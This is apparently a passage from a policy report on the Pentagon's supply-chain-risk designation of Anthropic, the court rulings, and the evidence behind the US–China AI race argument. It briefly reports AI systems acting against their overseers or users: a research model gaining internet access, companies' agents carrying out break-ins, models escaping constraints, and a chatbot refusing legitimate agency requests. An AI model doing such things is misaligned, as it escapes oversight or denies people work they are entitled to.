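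In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law did not reassure him.

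Hegseth's January 2026 memo, which told commanders to accept "imperfect alignment", also required an "any lawful use" term in the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. It is unclear whether the Act lets a president rewrite a supplier's terms. An order under the Act would have given Anthropic the immunity in section 707.

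Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth chose the designation. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would stop a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, so the military could keep using it in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February.

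### What the designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation keeps a supplier's products out of certain government systems and bars contractors from using them in their work on those systems. It does not stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's wider ban. Just Security describes the designation power as a way to protect the most sensitive military systems, and criticises its use to resolve a dispute over contract terms.

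Hegseth relied on two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
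| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require the responsible official to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### The military's case for control

Commanders need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. If a supplier can decide which lawful missions its product may be used for, an unelected company has some control over how the country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon.

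Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also called the model a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool the armed forces depend on.

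The government pointed to two incidents. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, in a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael wrote in his own memo that the existing contract clearly permitted it.

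In response, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges in May that the government could simply choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic also gave evidence that it could not interfere in an operation. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot see the military's requests, alter the model or shut it down. The company had no technical way to enforce its two limits, which were only contract terms. This addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown, but it addresses the fear of a hidden flaw in a future version less fully, because nobody can completely inspect a frontier model. However, the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and its lawyers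 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the remaining issue was whether officials trusted Anthropic.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and decided nearly every claim in Anthropic's favour in August. The company's main claim was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its speech. To win, Anthropic had to show that the speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have defeated the claim by proving that it would have taken the same measures regardless of the speech.

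Lin relied on officials' statements as evidence of their motive. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same two limits for two years without recording any supply-chain concern.

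She also doubted that officials believed their own warning. She thought it was inconsistent with their threat to use the Defense Production Act, because using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security. This is one of her weaker points, since a government can need a product and still distrust its maker. An email from Michael is much harder to reconcile with the warning. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract, even though a company willing to corrupt its model in secret would be just as dangerous after signing one.

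Lin ruled separately that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic. She read the section as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record did not show that he had considered any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The Pentagon never gave Anthropic a chance to correct the mistaken belief that the company could control Claude remotely.

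The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on security, but she found no "articulable" reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. At the hearing, she had asked whether ending a contract solely to silence criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

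### The appeals court ruling

The Washington court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

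In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He first noted that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He added that a later dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a continuing overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would do what the Pentagon needed.

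Katsas then applied the statute to those facts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology lobby group, explains that he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive. Because the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," a supplier that limits what its product will do can be a supply-chain risk.

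The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and then given it a fair chance to object. Section 4713 normally requires notice beforehand but allows a delay for an urgent security interest. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief that one formal determination, dated 3 March, reached it only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

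Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the statute's meaning. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that the majority's reading treats a contractor as certain to engage in manipulation as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

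"Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general phrase by the specific words before it, which favours Henderson's reading. The other side can point out that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and that in 2018 it wrote "any person" where the 2011 law had said "an adversary". I still find Henderson's reading more natural, because a company that openly states what its product may be used for is negotiating, and it would be odd to regulate negotiation in a law about sabotage.

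### Why the courts disagreed

The law explains some of the difference. The government told the appeals court in September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). A company fits legal wording that covers "any person" more easily than wording that covers "an adversary". Lin also had to judge Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which are much harder to justify than an exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems.

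The courts disagreed about free speech even though the same official made both designations on the same day after the same dispute, so the statutes cannot explain the disagreement. Lin treated Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon as the speech that officials were punishing. The appeals majority compared the refused contract term with Anthropic's support for regulation, and that comparison makes retaliation look less likely. An official can object to a company's terms and also want to punish it for complaining about them in public, so a court has to decide which motive was decisive.

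Deference also mattered. Lin examined whether the record supported the Pentagon's fears, while the majority said that "assessments of national security" call for "more deference". That deference helped the government especially because the definition of risk was broad. If the government had needed to show that Anthropic might commit sabotage, even deferential judges would have wanted some sign of hostility. But it only had to show that a supplier could restrict its product, and Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude provided most of the proof.

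### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Those cases give his prediction some support, but full-court rehearings are rare.

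The Pentagon can for now use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling against the section 3252 designation and the wider bans still stands, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal.

### What the dispute means for the race argument

A company that uses the race argument in court usually wants judges to trust officials' account of what national security requires. The Anthropic dispute shows how that trust could later hurt the company. In the Southaven suit, the government wants judges to accept the Pentagon's declaration that Grok is vital, which Judge Brown found irrelevant to the government's power to dismiss the case. If judges accept such declarations without testing them, they will find it hard to reject a declaration that an AI company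 is a threat. A company can lose officials' support after an election or a contract dispute.

In 2021, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned that antitrust bills would endanger national security. In 2026 it joined a brief supporting Anthropic, and it now complains that the appeals ruling undermines companies' freedom to set commercial terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, acted in a personal capacity to file a brief supporting Anthropic as well.

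The designation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that America must not slow its AI companies down. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and Lin noted that the government had not rebutted this estimate. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Officials could reasonably answer that winning a race for military AI is of little use if the military cannot control the result. But that position means giving up some speed for another public goal, as supporters of safety laws and injury claims also want to do.

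Supporters of the race argument can reply that military procurement is a special case. The government has broad authority to choose its suppliers, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), and in section 4713 Congress gave agency heads a specific power to exclude risky products. No comparable statute lets a defence secretary decide whether a parent may sue over a chatbot. Lin made the related point that the government has more latitude over speech when it manages its own contracts than when it regulates everyone else.

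The reply is right that a judge in a private injury suit would have little reason to follow either ruling as precedent. But for the same reason, companies cannot rely on the appeals court's deference in their own defence. xAI, for example, could not use it to excuse a missing air permit, because the NAACP is not questioning whom the Pentagon buys from.

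## Whether the facts support the race argument

No judge in these disputes has had to decide whether the race argument is factually correct, but by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about most of its steps.

### Whether China would carry on regardless

China's armed forces are buying AI. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that drove itself with help from models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, Reuters later reported. A Californian reporting rule or a lawsuit over a chatbot is very unlikely to persuade the Chinese government to stop pursuing military AI.

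Supporters of the race argument often also suggest that China leaves its own companies alone. In January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained that Biden had hamstrung American companies with his executive order without asking whether China would do the same to its own, which Sacks said it "obviously" would not.

He was wrong about consumer products. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding national rules, and many services must pass a security assessment and register with the government before they launch. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and sets a minimum of 2,000 questions for testing a model. Abiri reports that regulators held back Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, for about six months. Later models were often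 approved in weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

However, the 2023 rules cover only services for the public, not models that a laboratory trains for its own research or for the army. They also deal mostly with the content that chatbots may produce. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri quotes, thinks China's approach is lenient enough to give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. So the rules are good evidence that Beijing will delay a consumer product for the sake of another goal, but no evidence that it will delay a weapon.

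China may soon regulate AI more. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, November 2026). The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026).

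The essay has no legal force, and the promised legislation doesn't exist yet. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously might also decide to try to reach one first. But the essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger.

It isn't clear that China is trying to win the same race. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models one or two years behind America's while it catches up on chips, and puts those models into factories, robots and drones sooner than America does. He says this account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it deserves some caution. But it fits the "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council published in August 2025, which set targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, including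 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than that. Alexander makes an exception for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) also describes AI leadership as a national priority for Beijing.

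The harder problem for the race argument is that China's pace depends partly on America's. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, data and staff from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

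China will almost certainly build military AI whatever American courts do, but the courts' decisions will probably affect how fast it does so.

### How far ahead the United States is

Every model at the frontier from 2023 through the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. American models still held the top places in December 2026.

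The race argument is about delay, so the most useful measure is the time between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on 3 December for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. Measured this way, it grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

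Other researchers have measured the lag differently. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it from the length of the tasks models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses tests of hacking ability.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
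| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model on sale | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Barry | China's GLM-5.3 and closed models, on hacking | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Only the first row compares the two countries directly. The other rows are a fair guide to how the countries compare because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they leave out Chinese models that nobody can download.

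Newspapers more often report the gap as a percentage, which is much less useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed, and Caixin Global (2026) gave the report's figure as 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

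The gap then seemed to reopen. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added harder tests of software engineering, science and reasoning to its main index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") by the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026). The Chinese model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranked twelfth on the new one.

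Kimi is therefore 28% behind Claude on that index. On the index that Raschka used, which comes from the same firm, it is only 8% behind. The size of a percentage gap depends on how hard the test is, so a 3% gap doesn't mean that China's models are 3% less capable than America's. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure long and difficult work. If he is right, the easier tests understated the American lead.

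Hacking is the tested ability with the most obvious military use. In July 2026 the American and British governments' AI testing institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That lead may not have lasted long. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model scored 81% on a hacking test on which Kimi K3 had scored 33%, even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training.

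All these figures compare models that the public can use. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the best models in each country may be wider. None of the tests measures how well an army uses AI. A slightly worse model in thousands of drones may be more useful in a war than a better one in a data centre.

The United States is ahead in general-purpose models, and there is no serious evidence against that. The best Chinese models are probably three to seven months behind, though that figure could change with the next release or test. The narrower race argument depends on the lead in military AI, for which there is no comparable public measurement.

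### Whether a lead lasts

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that a lead of this kind is worth less than it sounds. They point out that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line. America won the race to the Moon by landing there, but no similar event would stop China from building AI, short of a war to prevent it.

Their more original claim is that the leader's advances help its competitors advance too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on ones that Meta had released, and Meta then studied DeepSeek's methods. The borrowing still goes both ways. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

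Companies also copy without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. It says they used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models.

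Secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem, because competitors can see from a successful product that its approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods private. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

Abiri makes the same case with test scores. On a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power for AI. This trend looks less impressive after the new results of late 2026, and votes on chatbot answers are not a good measure of strategic advantage.

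The claim that leads don't last is also ambiguous. Each American advance has stayed exclusive for only a few months, but as one spread, American companies made another, so the country has been ahead continuously since 2023. A supporter of the race argument can say that a permanent four-month lead is well worth protecting, even if no single model stays ahead for long. Arbel and Tokson partly agree. They think an American lead is worth having but no different in kind from a lead in any other industry, so the government should weigh it against other goals as it normally would.

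There are three reasons to think AI might be different. One is self-improvement. If AI speeds up AI research, a country four months ahead could use its better models to build the next ones faster, and its lead would grow. Qi suspects this has started and explains why American companies pulled away in the second half of 2026. But new models come out irregularly, and the tests also changed, so the scores alone can't establish the cause.

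American companies' own reports are mixed on whether AI is speeding up their research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its chief later said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026).

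Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement gives a lasting lead only if the returns keep growing, whereas technologies normally become harder to improve. They also expect electricity and factories to become the limit, which would favour China. They overstate this point by writing that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. China added about 430 gigawatts, which is roughly a third of the American total but still several times what the United States added that year.

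Another reason is that the ability to make advanced chips doesn't spread as easily as other knowledge, because a chip factory takes years to build and depends on skills that nobody has written down. Arbel and Tokson accept that a few countries have kept leads in chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft for decades. Alexander writes that Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up on chips. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that by November 2026, export controls and an American crackdown on distillation were hurting Chinese laboratories enough that their models might fall up to nine months behind.

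The last reason is that a short lead can be enough if a country uses it in time. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. A few months' head start is valuable for making such repairs, and an attacker could use the same months to break in.

So there is strong evidence that a particular advance spreads within months, but much weaker evidence on whether self-improvement will turn a small lead into a permanent one, because nobody has seen the process run for long. That possibility is the best factual case for the race argument, but it helps a company resist a law or lawsuit only if complying or being sued slows the company's research. Much of the lead also depends on keeping secrets, which some regulation helps companies do. California's SB 53, for instance, makes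 large developers publish how they protect unreleased models from theft.

### Whether rules and lawsuits slow companies down

Supporters of the race argument rarely say how much time a rule would cost. Alexander tries to work it out for the safety laws that legislators have actually passed or proposed, such as SB 53. Two non-profit groups that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He assumes that a large company would need $25 million to do the same, and compares this with a training cost of at least $25 billion for GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released:

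$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1%

People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay rather than testing, and they suggested 1%. He adds another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits. If America could otherwise train a model 10 times as large as China's, the combined 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

His numbers can also give an answer in days. He thinks that 10 times as much computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If each further multiplication by 10 is worth the same again, then raising the cost of training by 2% loses

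(log 1.02 ÷ log 10) × 12 months ≈ 0.1 months

or about three days. With the two-year figure, it is about six days. If Alexander's estimate is five times too low and the rules add 10%, the loss is two to four weeks.

These figures are rough. The training cost was a guess about a future model, and compliance would take up a larger share of a smaller budget. The estimate also doesn't apply to strict rules. A law that capped the size of models, or required official approval before release, could delay a developer by months. SB 1047 would have been somewhere in between, because it would have made developers hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk.

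Alexander thinks rules on the use of AI are a bigger danger. A hospital or a small business might avoid AI if it had to assess every system for discrimination and hear appeals, as Colorado's now-repealed law would have required in many cases. If China hopes to win by using AI more widely, this kind of law would matter more than a safety test that OpenAI can easily afford. This is a good argument against some laws, but it supports only the economic version of the race argument.

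Abiri takes the opposite view from most companies and argues that good rules can speed up innovation. His evidence comes mostly from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" where companies could test new products under supervision. Authorisation took 40% less time than usual, and companies in the scheme raised 15% more money.
- American regulators took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before a 1992 law let them charge fees and hire staff. The median later fell to about 9.9 months.
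- A review of 58 studies found that strict but flexible environmental rules generally raised productivity.

This evidence supports Abiri's argument less than he suggests. The regulator chose which companies entered the sandbox, and it may have chosen promising ones. The drug figures show that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but they don't show that drugs reach the market faster with regulation than without it. They also leave out the years that companies spend on clinical trials. Abiri also concedes that bad rules do harm. He cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost American banks over $50 billion a year, and a survey in which 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

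Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison with AI, and the results were worse. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data. Still, a fall of that size is hard to reconcile with the view that regulation does almost no harm to innovation.

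The argument about lawsuits also has a famous example in small aircraft. American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, one of the largest manufacturers, stopped making its piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna then resumed production. Liability probably contributed to the decline, but recession, fuel prices and a large supply of used planes also hurt the industry.

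Cessna made modest profits on planes that could crash decades later, whereas the leading AI companies are far richer and replace their products within months. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and lost its work with the Pentagon, yet by December 2026 it still had the highest-scoring model in the world. It might have been further ahead without those losses, but if lawsuits seriously damaged a frontier company's research, the damage should be visible at Anthropic.

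The evidence fairly strongly suggests that reporting and testing rules delay frontier companies by days or weeks rather than months. Badly designed rules and large numbers of injury claims could plausibly hold back small companies, and there are precedents for both. Nobody has produced a good estimate of how much ordinary damages suits delay frontier research, so a company that cites such a delay should have to prove it.

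Abiri also rejects the assumption that speed brings security. He argues that faster deployment without safeguards also helps enemies, first with hacking and disinformation, later with biological weapons, and eventually through AI that nobody controls. The break-ins by American companies' own agents in 2026 show that haste does some harm to security. They can't show that this harm outweighs the benefit of a lead, because there is no agreed way to measure either.

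### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 come close to an experiment on the effects of delay. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI describes this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and says there that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

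OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it reliably did what people intended (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

None of this let China take the lead. In the December rankings that Qi describes, GPT-6.2 Astra tied with a Google model for second place, scoring 62, 15 points above the best Chinese model. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and the first stopped only part of the company's training.

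This evidence is limited. OpenAI chose when to stop and could restart at any time, which a company under a court order can't do. Its American competitors kept working, so the country's lead never depended on OpenAI alone. A pause across the whole industry might have set the country back more. A lost month could also matter more later, if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

Even so, OpenAI has warned since 2024 that outside rules could make America lose its advantage over China, and in 2026 it accepted a longer delay than most proposed safety rules seem likely to cause. It evidently thought the delay was worth it. The episode is reasonably good evidence that one leading company can lose several weeks to safety work without the United States losing its lead.

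### Chip sales to China

If officials believed that every month of the American lead was vital, they would probably guard the country's largest advantage, computing power, most carefully. The government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but under Trump it has repeatedly loosened the limits.

In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision within months, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. He signed the order against state AI laws the same week.

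Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If the U.S. government allowed sales to China of an advanced Nvidia chip then under discussion, the United States would add about twice as much.

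Using the same rule of thumb as before, a fall from 10 times to 2 times is worth

(log 5 ÷ log 10) × 12 months ≈ 8 months

or about 17 months if 10 times as much computing power is worth two years. The comparable loss from safety rules was three to six days. The comparison is crude, because it applies a rule about total computing power to one year's additions. The chip in the projection was also more advanced than the H200, so Trump's actual decision should have had a smaller effect. But the difference is so large that even a big error would leave chip sales as the more serious threat to the lead.

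Sacks and Nvidia defend the sales by arguing that if Chinese developers can buy American chips, they will keep depending on American technology, and Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, will have fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips. The sales also pay for Nvidia's research. Beijing may share some of this view, since in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

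Alexander answers that China is determined to make its own chips anyway and would use American ones in the meantime. He also objects to the related claim that shortages have made Chinese engineers more efficient. People who believe shortages help a country's AI, he says, should welcome strict safety rules in America, but they don't. He is more persuasive than Sacks about the next few years, because a Chinese lab with more chips can train larger models. The effect over ten years is harder to predict.

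The U.S. government has also slowed American companies directly when it saw reason to. Besides excluding Anthropic from military work, it abruptly withdrew the company's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, according to The Straits Times.

The race argument could still be true despite this, since a government can act against its own beliefs, and some of the argument's supporters have opposed the chip sales. But this shows quite clearly that the administration will trade part of America's lead for revenue and influence over the Chinese market. How much of the lead it has given up is uncertain, because that depends on how many chips China buys and how China uses them.

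## Whether a real race would justify limiting legal claims

Even if a lawsuit would slow an American developer and thereby make the country less safe, the person suing would still have an injury. Before barring the claim, a legislature or court would need to decide whether the security loss is larger than the harm to that person, and whether the country could compensate them without slowing the developer.

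### Why liability might make companies too careful

A company usually collects only part of the benefit of what it makes. If a developer finishes a better air-defence model three months early, everyone in the country is slightly safer, including millions of people who never pay the developer anything. But if the developer injures someone, a court can make it pay for the whole injury. A company in this position will be more cautious than the public should want.

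Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, develops the general form of this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever a user used the answer to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse far too often, and people with innocent questions would not get useful answers. National defence fits the argument even better than medicine, because the armed forces can't protect only the people who paid for a particular model.

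Supporters of limits can add that courts are bad at weighing such benefits. A jury hears one injured person's story in detail, while the harm from a delay is spread over the whole country, and officials may have to keep evidence of that harm secret. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that litigation is slow and expensive, drives out small companies, and often gives injured people little relief. If so, limiting lawsuits would harm the public less than it seems.

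But the argument leaves out what developers gain by moving fast. The Pentagon pays for the models it uses, so developers are already paid for some of the security benefit. A developer that releases a model a month before an American competitor may also win that competitor's customers, which does little or nothing for national security. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, warns that winner-take-all races may distort the market. Companies may therefore already be moving faster than the public should want, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

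Ramakrishnan argues for limits on liability that fall well short of immunity. He wants courts to rely mainly on negligence rather than strict liability, because in a negligence case the court can ask whether the benefits justified the risk. If even negligence suits would suppress something valuable, judges can rule that companies owe no duty of care in that kind of case. But he rejects the view that developers should never be liable when people misuse their models.

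### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm to other people. A month of extra testing would cost $40 million and cut that chance to 1%. The expected saving is:

(0.02 − 0.01) × $10 billion = $100 million

The testing leaves the public $60 million better off after its cost is subtracted. The testing is therefore worth doing unless the month's delay does more than $60 million of harm to national security.

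Suppose the developer could afford to pay the full $10 billion, which a real company might not. Its choice then depends on the law:

| | Full liability | Immunity | Indemnity without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected cost if it skips the testing | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer's expected cost if it does the testing | $140 million | $40 million | $40 million |
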